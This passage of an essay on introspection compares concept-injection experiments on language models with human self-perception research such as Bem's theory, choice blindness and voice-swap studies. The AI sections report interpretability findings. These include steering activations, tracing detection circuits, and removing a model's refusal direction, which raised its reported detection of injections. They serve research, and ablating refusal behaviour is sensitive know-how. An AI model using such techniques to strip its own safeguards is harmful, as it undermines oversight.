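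In a second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. Without an injection, this never led either model to report one. When a concept was injected, the visible word improved identification of the concept more than detection of the injection. In Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 percentage points for identification and 11.4 for detection.

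They then stopped steering Qwen at the end of the question, before it began to reply. Its detection rate hardly changed, but with injections at layers 50 to 90 it mentioned the right concept much less often. The timing of its replies was consistent with this. Qwen often committed to a detection with its first token. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and its correct guesses came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35.

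Lederman and Mahowald conclude that an internal signal lets the model detect that something is unusual but not identify what it is. When the model correctly names the injected concept, it does so because steering a model towards a concept tends to make it talk about that concept. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people notice something real about their own processing and then make up an explanation of its content.

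This gives only limited support to the idea that the model names the concept by inference from its output. Steering might produce the right word directly, as in the "love" example, without the model reading anything. Or it might influence the opening words of the reply, which the model then reads and interprets. Only the second process relies on output. Both could explain why correct guesses come late, since a longer reply gives steering more chances to produce the word and also gives the model more text to read. An experimenter could try to distinguish them by replacing the words between the detection and the guess with neutral ones. If the model still named the concept as often, it would not need to read its own words to do so.

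The direct push is also the more suspect of the two, because a model that merely output "bread" would have no reason for its answer. It would have a reason if it had noticed its sentences drifting towards loaves and inferred that the concept was bread.

The experiment in which steering stopped early also has a gap, because stopping made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the right concept for injections at layers 20 to 40. This range includes layer 30, where detection peaked, and the layers where Lederman and Mahowald think detection is most credible. They base this view on a control in which they steered Qwen but asked whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself, which suggests that steering had made it more likely to say yes to such questions. At layers 20 to 35 it said yes much more often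 about itself.

In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers took this difference as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They have since withdrawn that interpretation. The question about another model used a much longer prompt, and when they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, it detected injections less often too. A short prompt about another model raised the rate of yes answers, although a gap often remained. Even at layer 30, the strongest steering led Qwen to claim in 29% of trials that it could feel hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injections in itself more often than it did either of these, so agreeableness probably doesn't fully explain those reports.

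Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs that a model does have some access to the content of injected concepts. They injected concepts only into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied any injection, but a technique that converts intermediate activations into word predictions revealed signs of one that faded in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. Its answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts they had injected, up from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, though perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would take about 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering can leave traces that make a concept more probable without the model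 recognising them as such.

These denials illustrate an advantage that an internal route could have. A model that judged its state by reading its own reply would find a denial and conclude that nothing had happened, even though its activations held better evidence. This is a reason to prefer the internal route when it is more reliable, regardless of whether anyone else can read the text.

### Inside the detection mechanism

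Two studies from 2026 traced how an injected vector leads a model to report it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey (2026), examined Google's Gemma 3 27B with a tool that breaks part of the network's computation into features, each active for particular kinds of text or condition. Some features, called gates, promote the answer "No" by default. An injected vector activates a scattered set of other features, called "evidence carriers", which suppress the gates so that the model can answer "Yes". When Macar and colleagues reset the top-ranked gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

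They also found that naming the concept relies mostly on different mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection from identification. The separation also matters because detection is the better safeguard against causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces an accurate report without going through the state reported. An injection of "bread" has an obvious way to produce the word "bread", but no direct connection to the idea of having been injected.

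The ability to tell injected trials from controls came from later training. Before that training, Gemma claimed an injection in about 42% of trials, whether or not one had occurred. Another model, OLMo, has public versions from each stage of training, and reliable detection first appeared after a stage that teaches the model to prefer better replies to worse ones. Training can also suppress the reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that produces refusals from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but the model also falsely reported an injection in 7.3% of control trials. A low rate of self-report may therefore partly reflect what a model has learned to say about itself.

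*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, from September 2026, describes a test in which the model cannot use its own output as evidence. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the experimenters add a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model has to answer with the label of the affected token or "none", and only its first output token counts. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters averaged between 44% and 66% correct on trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. The experimenters had already selected concepts that worked well, so these rates are not typical. On trials without an injection, the models correctly answered "none" between 63% and 89% of the time.

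The study traced the answers to attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. One small group influences whether the model reports a position, and another, in a later layer, helps select which position it reports. When the experimenters gave the first group activations from an injection at one position and the second group activations from an injection at another, the models named the second group's position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first group's in 3% to 5%. The models had written nothing before they answered, so they clearly have some internal route from injection to report, though it may be quite specialised.

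### Anomaly or injection

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection tests for information that the input does not contain, but they doubt that models detect injections as such. In Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that detected only that its state was unusual would score just as well. To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept but the experimenters do not alter its activations.

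Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the choice was between an injection and no injection. But they also often classified the gaslight trials as injections, which is only weak evidence against them because neither option described what had happened. Singh and colleagues got stronger evidence by adding manipulation of the prompt as a third option. Llama then performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen strongly favored the answer that nothing had happened, even though the instruction was in both models' prompts. The experiment doesn't cover the Claude models, and Singh and colleagues say that their results do not show an incapacity for introspection.

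*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an anomaly in one's own activations is introspection, provided the report meets Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality and the model does more than put the change straight into words. The strength of this reply depends on what the model claims. Sensitivity to oddity is a good basis for reporting that something is unusual, but a poor one for reporting that a researcher has injected a thought, because the model might have said the same after an odd prompt.

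Singh and colleagues also describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be reliable, and the internal state would directly cause them. Yet Singh and colleagues deny that such a system monitors its states in the sense that interests them. A direct internal cause is therefore not enough for introspection in their sense, just as it was not enough in Lindsey's "love" example.

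### A control or a definition

Internality can be read as an experimental control or as a condition on self-knowledge. On the first reading, researchers should set aside any report that the model could have based on its own text, because such a report is poor evidence of an internal route. On the second, a model that did base its report on its own text does not know its own state.

Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did about as well, so the original successes did not require access to internal states. A model's earlier outputs are part of its input and can provide the same kind of shortcut, so experiments need to control for them.

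Most of Lindsey's wording fits this reading. He presents the criteria as conditions for a response to *demonstrate* introspective awareness, and allows that a model might introspect without showing it. He also rejects any description that someone could infer from the model's earlier outputs. That is a sensible precaution in an experiment, but it would be a strange definition of introspection. A model could write "amphitheaters" and then detect the injection through its activations alone, ignoring the word. The experimenter would still have to discard the trial, because the model could have read the word instead.

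Lindsey goes further in places. He says that the influence *must* be internal, contrasts reading one's outputs with "genuine introspection", and prefers Song and colleagues' definition, which is based on privileged access, over the lightweight one. These passages support a condition on introspection but not on self-knowledge in general, and Lindsey never claims the broader condition. He suggests keeping "introspection" for access to internal states and using terms such as "self-knowledge" for a model's ability to predict its own behaviour.

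Anyone who wants the stronger condition needs to explain why passing through a sampled token would prevent a true, grounded report from being knowledge. Appealing to privacy assumes the observer premise, which is the point in dispute. Unreliability doesn't explain it either, because Opus 4.1 missed most injections by the internal route, while a model can get a good estimate of its temperature by calculating from its own text and logits. Failure to recognise one's own state is also not the explanation, because the model that says "love" fails in this way without any loop, and the model that stopped at "amphitheaters" may have recognised its state through one. A model can also mistake whose words it is reading on an internal route, as Opus 4.1 did when a planted intention led it to accept a word it had not chosen. The missing argument would have to identify a fault that *every* route through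 output has and that is serious enough to rule out knowledge. Injection experiments cannot provide this argument because they are designed to exclude those routes.

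## People who infer their attitudes from their own behaviour

The American social psychologist Daryl Bem argued in *Self-Perception* (1967) and *Self-Perception Theory* (1972) that people often find out what they like, believe and feel by observing their own behaviour. In one of his examples, a man who is asked whether he likes brown bread says he guesses he does, since he is always eating it, and his wife could have answered for him on the same evidence.

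### Bem's two postulates

Bem's first postulate is that people come to "know" their attitudes, emotions and other internal states partly by inferring them from their own overt behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurs. His second is that, to the extent that internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable", a person is functionally in the same position as an outside observer, who has only external cues to go by. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* reports that Bem's theory is still the most cited explanation of that effect, in which people start to behave in ways that match their avatars' appearance.

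The quotation marks around "know" are Bem's own. He wanted to explain how people arrive at statements about their attitudes, and his explanation could be correct even if many of those statements were false.

*An Attitude Strength and Self-Perception Framework*, a paper on job satisfaction, describes two limits on Bem's theory. A person's behaviour should affect her view of her own attitude only if the attitude is weak, and only if she acted by choice, because forced behaviour is poor evidence of what anyone wants. Given the first limit, the joke about the two behaviourists doesn't count against Bem, since a man with toothache has strong internal cues and doesn't need to infer his pain from his groans.

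### One dollar or twenty

Bem's best-known evidence came from re-examining a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith. They had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as repeatedly giving wooden pegs a quarter turn. They then offered some students $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Afterwards an interviewer asked all the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Those who had received $1 gave the highest ratings.

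Festinger and Carlsmith explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. They suggested that its size depends on *D* / (*D* + *C*), where *D* is the sum of the thoughts that clash with a given thought and *C* is the sum of those that fit it. Being paid $20 adds a lot to *C*, because it explains why the student told the lie. Being paid $1 adds little, so the student reduces the conflict by deciding that the tasks weren't so bad.

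Bem thought the discomfort was unnecessary to explain the result. He played 75 other students a recording that described one participant's session, including what the participant said to the next person and what he was paid for it. Bem then asked the students to estimate how much the participant had enjoyed the tasks.

| Condition | Participants' own ratings | Estimates by Bem's observers |
|---|---|---|
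| No request to praise the tasks | −0.45 | −1.56 |
| Praised them for $1 | +1.35 | +0.52 |
| Praised them for $20 | −0.05 | −1.96 |

The observers had told no lie and had no conflict to reduce, yet they too rated the $1 participant's enjoyment well above the others'. Their reasoning was sensible. Suppose an observer thinks one student in four enjoyed the tasks. She also thinks that 90% of those who enjoyed them would praise them for $1, but only 30% of those who were bored. A student who enjoyed the tasks is then three times as likely to praise them as one who was bored, so hearing praise should raise her estimate that the student enjoyed them from 25% to 50%. She thinks nearly anyone would praise the tasks for $20, so she learns almost nothing from praise in that case.

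Nearly all the students agreed to the request for either sum, bored or not. The observer wrongly assumes that a bored student would be hard to persuade. A participant who made the same assumption about himself would conclude that he had enjoyed turning pegs.

The match between the two columns shows that external cues were sufficient to produce the pattern, but not that the participants relied on them. Russell Jones and colleagues objected in 1968 that Bem's observers, unlike the participants, did not know the participants' initial opinions. They found that observers who knew these opinions did not reproduce the pattern. Bem and Keith McConnell replied in 1970 that participants may not know their initial opinions either. Students who had just written an essay against their own opinion tended to misremember that opinion as the one they now expressed.

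Observers' conclusions also depend on what they attend to. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who concentrated on the person in such an experiment tended to see inner motives, as did participants made self-conscious. Observers who concentrated on the situation tended to see external motives, as did participants who were not self-conscious. Outside observers of the same behaviour can therefore reach different conclusions, and participants might agree with one observer but not another.

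Other researchers tried to decide between the theories by reminding participants of their initial attitudes. Dissonance theorists expected the reminder to increase attitude change by making the conflict more noticeable, while self-perception theorists expected it to reduce the change by strengthening the internal cues. Greenwald (1975) argued that such tests could not be decisive because nobody could derive clearly contradictory predictions from the two theories.

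Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper proposed in 1977 that dissonance theory and self-perception theory were each right about different cases. They had students write in support of a political position other than their favourite, which was either one they still found acceptable or one they rejected. In both groups, students who had a free choice about writing moved towards the position they wrote for. Some of the students worked in a small booth and could blame it for any unease they felt. These students no longer changed their attitudes when they wrote for a position they rejected, but still did when they wrote for an acceptable one. Discomfort therefore seemed to matter only when people's behaviour clashed with their attitudes. When it was only slightly out of line, they adjusted their attitudes without discomfort, as Bem would expect.

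### Heartbeats and felt-tip pens

In 1966, Stuart Valins tested whether people would draw conclusions from a bodily reaction they had not had. Men looked at ten slides of semi-nude women while listening to what they thought were their own heartbeats. The sounds were a recording, and their rate changed for half of the slides. The men rated the women in those slides as more attractive than the others, and were more likely to choose their pictures when offered some pictures to take home. The effect was much weaker in men who knew that the sounds were not heartbeats.

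On Bem's account, the men treated the change in their pulse as evidence of attraction. Valins considered whether the sound instead made them look harder at the picture and find more in it to like. In support of this, John Barefoot and Ronald Straub found in 1971 that the effect depended on having enough time to look at the slides. If the men had talked themselves into finding a woman attractive, their reports may have been true by the time they gave them. The sound would then have helped create the attitude and been poor evidence of any earlier one.

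In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. One group drew for a certificate with a gold seal, a second received the same certificate as a surprise, and a third received nothing. One to two weeks later, the children who had drawn for the certificate spent 8.6% of their free play time with the pens, compared with 18.1% for the surprise group and 16.7% for the group with no certificate. The researchers suggested that a child who draws to earn something concludes that she isn't drawing for fun. But they measured the children's play, not what the children thought about drawing, so the children may instead have lost interest because they disliked working for prizes.

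### What has replicated

The effect of expected rewards has held up fairly well. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 studies and found that people spent less free time on an activity after receiving tangible rewards for it, though other reviewers disputed how general the effect is. The attitude-change experiments have held up less well. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment that reported an implausibly large effect from 30 participants, ten in each condition.

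Most of the laboratories asked two groups of students to write arguments for higher tuition fees, and reminded only one group that they were free to refuse. A third group wrote about a neutral topic. Students who heard the reminder felt much freer to decline (6.50 on a nine-point scale, against 4.44), but the researchers detected no effect on their attitudes. Support for higher fees rose by 1.00 point among students who wrote the arguments with the reminder and 0.97 among those who wrote them without it. It rose by only 0.47 among students who wrote about the neutral topic, so writing the arguments had a small effect.

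This result is a problem for dissonance theorists, many of whom had treated choice as essential. It is also a problem for Bem, since behaviour under instruction should tell a person less about her attitudes. Vaidis and colleagues also count it against Bem that students who argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, because self-perception involves no such feelings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a person can feel uncomfortable and still draw a conclusion from what she has written, and the more uncomfortable students were less favourable to higher fees.

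A simpler explanation is that some students found their own arguments persuasive. If so, they treated those arguments as a case for higher fees, not as evidence of what they already thought. The students also began with clear views against the policy, so by Bem's second postulate they had little need to consult their behaviour. Sleegers et al. (2024) conclude in *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentators, that there are substantial concerns about the reliability of this whole type of experiment. If they are right, Bem's theory loses much of its best-known support, though the idea that people sometimes consult their own behaviour does not depend on that support.

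*Optimizing the ingredients for imagery-based interpretation bias modification for depressed mood* describes a study that isolates the inference more neatly. Participants rated holiday destinations before and after making a blind choice, which their existing preferences could not have guided. They later rated the places they had "chosen" more highly, but only if they believed that they, rather than a computer, had made the choice. If they were inferring a preference from the choice, they did not gain knowledge of an existing attitude, because people can learn an attitude from their behaviour only if the attitude influenced that behaviour.

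### Ryle and Carruthers

Bem's position had a philosophical forerunner in Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which describes eavesdropping on ourselves. Ryle held that the methods of finding out facts about oneself and about other people "are much the same." The claim is most convincing for traits of character. Ryle noted that a vain man never feels vain. He can discover his vanity only by noticing how often he steers the conversation towards his successes, which his friends may have noticed long before. For passing thoughts and feelings, Ryle gave special weight to unstudied talk, which is what people say without choosing their words for effect.

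Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, defends a more detailed theory in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argues that humans use a single mental faculty to work out what they themselves think and what others think. The faculty receives only sensory information, which includes bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech as well as sights and sounds. It has no direct access to beliefs, decisions or intentions, so it has to infer them from sensory, behavioural and contextual cues. This process is fast and unconscious, which is why people have the impression of simply knowing what they think.

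Suppose the words "I'll ring Mum tonight" run through a woman's head. They could express a decision, a vague wish, or an excuse she is rehearsing for her sister. On Carruthers's theory, she can tell which only because her mind interprets the words in light of what else is going on. He also holds that inner speech begins as ordinary speech that the brain prepares but doesn't utter. The words in her head are therefore a kind of output, although nobody else can hear them. If a decision produced them, she knows about it by interpreting her own output.

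If Carruthers is right, a rule that excluded interpretation of one's own output would exclude most of what people know about their own attitudes, though not their knowledge of what they see, hear and imagine, which he thinks they have without interpretation. A critic might avoid this result by restricting the rule to *public* output, so that inner speech no longer counts. But then the woman would know of her decision if she said the words silently, but not in the same way if she muttered them in an empty kitchen, and it's hard to see why moving her lips should make that difference.

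The critic could also accept the consequence that people rarely know their own attitudes, but this is hard to defend. A man who says he intends to catch the 8.15 train usually turns up at the station, and other people plan their mornings around such statements. If he arrives at these statements by interpretation, then interpretation works well enough in ordinary cases to be a source of knowledge.

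Carruthers's view is far from settled. He relies heavily on experiments in which people misreport their attitudes without noticing and make mistakes like those they would make about somebody else. Critics reply that people may have direct access to their attitudes most of the time and use interpretation when that fails. Bem's theory allows for this because it applies only when internal cues are weak or ambiguous. Carruthers answers that a theory with two methods explains too little unless it predicts when people will use each, and that people cannot feel any difference between them.

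The psychologist Russell Hurlburt's studies also provide contrary testimony. Participants carry a beeper and note what was in their minds when it sounded, and some describe a definite thought that involved no words or images. Carruthers has to treat these descriptions as further interpretations, which is possible, but the participants would not recognise them as such. Even if direct access turns out to be common, Katherine's inference about a second child and the vain man's discovery still look like knowledge, and the strict rule would have to exclude them too.

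### Confident explanations that are false

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many cases of people wrongly explaining their own behaviour in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was of the best quality. Almost four times as many chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices with common-sense theories about why anyone would make them. An observer with the same theories would give the same mistaken explanation.

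These findings are strong evidence against people's explanations of their behaviour, but weaker evidence against their knowledge of their attitudes. A shopper who says that the right-hand pair is the best does think so, but is mistaken about why. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues led people to make mistakes about what they had chosen. In their 2005 experiment, 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on three of the 15 trials he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other one. Participants noticed the swap at the time on only about 13% of these trials. The figure rose to no more than 26% when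 the researchers included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Many participants explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

The researchers called this "choice blindness". They and others have since found it with jams, teas and answers to moral questionnaires, and later experimenters swapped people's words as they spoke. So the effect is not limited to photographs of strangers, which people might have only weak preferences about. It is stronger evidence against trusting self-interpretation than the stocking experiment, because participants were wrong about what they had preferred a few seconds earlier, and they sounded just as confident explaining choices they had not made as explaining their real ones.

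But the experiment depends on breaking the usual link between preference and apparent choice. Ordinarily, a person's preference leads to a choice, and she can infer what she preferred from seeing what she chose. Here the experimenter replaced her choice before she saw it again. Low detection rates show that people are poor at checking where their apparent choices came from, which is a serious weakness in any method that relies on those choices. They don't show how often the method goes wrong when nobody interferes.

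The false reports are not deviant in the way the climber's case is, either. His case is puzzling because his desire did cause the movement it gave him a reason to make. A participant who claims to have preferred a face she rejected is simply wrong. To get a deviant chain, we have to change the story. Suppose she prefers the woman on the left, but her attraction flusters her so much that she points to the right by mistake. The experimenter makes his usual swap and hands her the photograph on the left. "I liked her best," she says. Her report is true, and her preference helped to cause it, but only because the swap happened to undo her mistake. If she had pointed correctly, the same swap would have led her to say something false.

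This chain runs through her own output, but it is deviant because of the slip and the swap, not because she looked at a photograph to learn what she had chosen. Without the slip and the swap, the photograph would have been a good record of her preference.

### Moran and the authority to make up one's mind

Moran, a Harvard philosopher, objects that people who have to interpret themselves are alienated from their own attitudes. This objection would remain even if their interpretations were always correct. Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) starts from an observation by Gareth Evans. If someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider armies, treaties and governments, just as I would if asked whether there *will* be one. I can then say what I believe without examining my mind or my past behaviour. Philosophers call this feature of belief "transparency", because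 I answer the question about my mind by answering a question about the world.

Moran thinks transparency reflects a person's responsibility for her beliefs. She can settle what she believes by deciding what is true, and nobody else can settle it for her in that way. He describes a woman in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced, on good evidence, that she believes her brother betrayed her. When she considers her brother's conduct, she finds no reason to think he did. She can report the belief, but she cannot avow it, or state it as her own view of what happened. Moran says that for her the information might as well be about another person.

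The complaint has force. If a friend asks whether you believe his alibi and you reply that, judging from your recent behaviour, you probably do, you haven't taken a position, which is what he was asking you to do. A person who could discover her beliefs only from evidence would be unable to take responsibility for any of them, however accurate her discoveries.

Still, the woman lacks a kind of authority. Moran doesn't deny that she knows about her belief, and the case depends on her knowing, because her predicament is that she cannot stand behind the belief she knows she has. As with Katherine, alienation does not make the causal chain deviant, or even unreliable. Moran's objection also has little to do with indirectness, since a person who follows his preferred method considers armies and treaties and may pay no attention to her mind at all.

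His method also has limits. It doesn't work for toothache, moods or vanity, because a person can't find out whether she has them by deciding what is true about the world. And a person who deliberates about a question may form a new belief without discovering the one that has been guiding her. Eric Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely affirms that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is surprised when a black student makes a clever remark, and she needs more evidence to be convinced that he is bright than she needs for other students. If she asks herself what is true, she will give the same answer as before. She may never learn how she judges her students unless she looks at her reactions in class and the marks she has given.

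## People who learn from their own voice and movements

Juliet can learn from her reactions in class only if she pays attention to them. Speech is harder to ignore, because people hear nearly everything they say. Psychologists disagree about whether hearing their own speech only lets speakers check that the right words came out or also helps determine what they believe they said. If it helps determine what they believe they said, then people gain self-knowledge through their own outputs in ordinary conversation.

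### A finished message or a rough idea

According to *comparator models*, a speaker first forms a message, then turns it into words and sounds, and compares the result with what she intended. The Dutch psycholinguist Willem Levelt set out the most influential version in his book *Speaking* (1989). In his theory, a component called the conceptualizer produces the message, which later stages turn into words, sounds and mouth movements. The speaker checks for errors with the same system she uses to understand other people's speech. This system receives her speech plan through an inner loop before she speaks, and the sound of her voice through an outer loop. If she means to mention a cup of coffee but says "cuff of coffee", she can notice the slip because she knows what she meant.

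Nozari's *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (2020) quotes Levelt as saying that a great advantage of such a theory is that controlling one's own speech is like attending to somebody else's. So even in a comparator model, the speaker observes her own words as a listener would, but she can also compare them with the message she meant to convey.

According to *inferential models*, a speaker may not always have a finished message before she talks. In *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) argue that people often start to speak with only a rough idea of what they will say, and listen to themselves partly to find out what they are saying. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who complained in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that Levelt's theory starts only after the conceptualizer has done most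 of the hard work. Dennett proposed that many processes in the brain suggest words at the same time and compete to control what is said, so the content of a remark may not be settled until the speaker makes it.

The two kinds of model make different predictions about a speaker who says one word and hears another. If she compares what she hears with a finished message, she should notice at once that the word isn't hers. If she works out what she said from the available evidence, she may accept it.

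### Saying "grey" and hearing "green"

*Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) tested these predictions on 78 Swedish speakers. In a Stroop task, participants saw the names of colours and had to say what colour each word was printed in. If the word "green" appeared in grey, the right answer was "grey". They wore sound-insulating headphones that played their own voices back with a delay of 8 milliseconds.

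On four of the 250 trials, the software blocked the participant's voice and played a recording of them saying a different word earlier in the test. Someone who correctly said "grey" would hear herself say "green", or the reverse. The two words sound alike in Swedish (*grå* and *grön*), and the substitute was always the printed word, so it was a mistake she might have made. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

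When the recording started within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the spoken word, participants detected 32% of the swaps and were certain about only 4%. The 32% includes cases where they expressed only vague confusion or claimed to have noticed something after the researchers explained the trick. When the timing was worse, they detected about 56%. Across all timings, 91 swaps went undetected.

| Response to an undetected swap | Trials | Share |
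|---|---|---|
| Reported saying the word they had heard | 35 | 38.5% |
| Corrected themselves, for example with "I mean grey" | 15 | 16.5% |
| Gave the word they had really said, but revealed afterwards that they thought they were correcting a mistake | 27 | 29.7% |
| Unclear | 14 | 15.4% |

Lind and colleagues add up the first three rows and conclude that participants accepted 85% of the undetected words as their own. The first row gives the firmest evidence, because the third depends on what people said in an interview after the test. The first row contains 35 plainly false reports from the 155 trials analysed, or 23%. When nobody had interfered, participants answered the same question correctly 99.4% of the time.

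The participants' false reports were about what they had said, and it is less clear that they had lost track of what they meant. Someone who says "I mean grey" knows which answer she intended. Lind and colleagues conclude that people use hearing to find out both which words they said and what they meant, but the experiment is better evidence for the first conclusion than for the second.

### How often people miss a swap

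In a 2015 critique, speech researchers at University College London calculated that participants had detected about 73% of the swaps, which would make hearing an unlikely main source of knowledge about one's own speech. Lind and colleagues had excluded 129 trials that came after a participant's first detection. Counting all of these as detections gives the critics' figure, since participants accepted the swapped word in 77 of 284 usable trials, or 27%.

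The Lund researchers replied that participants who catch one swap start looking for others, so later trials no longer show how people normally listen to themselves. They also reported the results for each participant's first swap alone. Participants detected 38% of these, and half of the detected swaps were badly timed. The 38% seems the best single figure, because no earlier swap had put participants on their guard, and it means that most people missed the first swap.

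The critics also pointed out that a voice in headphones sounds different from one's own voice, which one normally hears partly through the bones of the skull. The recording may just have distracted people, and a stranger's voice might have worked as well. The experiment had no condition with another voice to rule this out. The Lund researchers replied that people might use anybody's speech as evidence of what they had said if it was plausible enough in context. That answer helps the inferential model but makes the method seem less discriminating.

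The third objection was that the effort of suppressing the printed word to name the colour may have left participants less able to monitor themselves. The Lund researchers thought the task made monitoring unusually easy, since there was a single right answer and participants had just seen it. Both points are reasonable, and we cannot infer from the experiment how often people would accept a substituted word in ordinary conversation.

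A participant who hears the wrong word might sensibly accept it as her own. People made mistakes on about 2% of ordinary trials. If she thinks there is one chance in 100,000 that someone has secretly replaced her voice, a slip of the tongue is 2,000 times as likely to be the reason she heard "green". Her feeling of having said "grey" would have to be very clear to outweigh those odds. Once she knows that the experimenter is swapping words, a swap becomes a more likely explanation, which fits the evidence that people catch more swaps after they have caught one.

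### Other routes to one's own words

Lind (2014), in *Semantic Self-monitoring in Speech*, warned a different set of participants about the swaps and told them to stop talking as soon as they heard one. More than half of their interruptions came within 350 milliseconds, and some came in under 100. This suggests that hearing can be fast enough to explain interruptions that supporters of Levelt's inner loop had considered too quick for speakers to have heard the error.

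But other evidence also supports the inner loop. Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, describes an experiment by Lackner and Tuller in which loud noise drowned out the speakers' voices. They still caught their errors, and caught them faster than when they could hear themselves. In another experiment, by Motley, Camden and Baars, people made fewer slips when the slip would have produced a taboo word, and their skin showed a stronger stress response. They had apparently detected and suppressed the word before saying it.

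So people seem to have some means of checking their words without hearing them. Nozari and others think this inner check involves no listening. In their model, the brain measures how closely the leading candidates for the next word or sound compete, and treats close competition as a sign of a probable error. Lind and Hartsuiker (2020) object in *Self-Monitoring in Speech Production* that this signal would not reveal which word was wrong or what was wrong with it. A speaker with only this signal would resemble the language models that seem to detect an injected concept without being able to name it.

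Lind and Hartsuiker also compare speech monitoring to depth perception, in which people combine several cues and may rely more on some when others are missing. A speaker can feel her tongue and jaw, hear herself through the air and through her skull, and watch her listener's face. She has evidence about her speech that an observer lacks. In the swap experiment, this evidence was often not enough to correct what speakers heard. It may still have helped them decide whose voice it was, since a sound that starts at the same moment as a speaker's own mouth movement is probably hers. That would explain why badly timed swaps were easier to detect.

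### A happier voice

Later experiments changed the speaker's tone but not the words. In *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers’ emotional states* (2016), Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues made people's voices sound happier, sadder or more afraid as they talked. Only 14% of the speakers detected the change, and the others' moods shifted to match it. The researchers saw this as support for Bem's self-perception theory.

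Goupil, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed*, asked what happens when speakers do notice. Their 48 participants read 36 short scenarios aloud, such as receiving good or bad news, talked about how they would feel in each, and then rated the feeling. The software made their voices sound happy in a third of the scenarios and sad in another third. Afterwards, 31 participants showed no sign of noticing the changes. These participants gave more positive ratings when their voices sounded happy than when their voices were unaltered. They were also less sure of their feelings when their voices sounded sad, although the sad voice did not make their ratings more negative. The 17 who had noticed showed neither effect.

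Speakers tend to lower their pitch when they hear it rise, and 15 of the 31 who hadn't noticed the change still adjusted theirs. Goupil and colleagues took the adjustment as a sign that part of the speech system had detected the mismatch. The false tone no longer affected the ratings of speakers who adjusted their pitch. If this is right, a person may have some protection against tampering that she could never report.

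The groups were small, and the effects were modest. The participants also rated how they would feel in an imagined situation, so their ratings were partly predictions. As with Valins's false heartbeats, the sound may have changed the feeling and not just the participant's opinion of it.

In the scenarios without any manipulation, participants spoke at a slightly higher pitch when they went on to report positive feelings than when they went on to report negative ones. An unaltered voice therefore carries some information about the speaker's emotions, and she can learn something about them by listening to it.

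### What the swap adds

People normally use the sound of their own voice to monitor their speech throughout their lives. Adults who lose their hearing can remain intelligible for years, but some features of their speech deteriorate. People with normal hearing raise their voices almost automatically in a noisy room. The false reports in the swap experiment arose because the experimenter replaced the sound of the speakers' own voices with a recording. Without such interference, hearing oneself say "grey" is an excellent reason to believe that one said it.

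As with the swapped photographs, the trick could produce a true report by a deviant causal chain. Suppose a participant mistakenly reads out the printed word, "green", just as the software plays her recorded "green". She then truly reports that she said "green". The recording makes the chain deviant, because she would have heard "green" even if she had said "grey".

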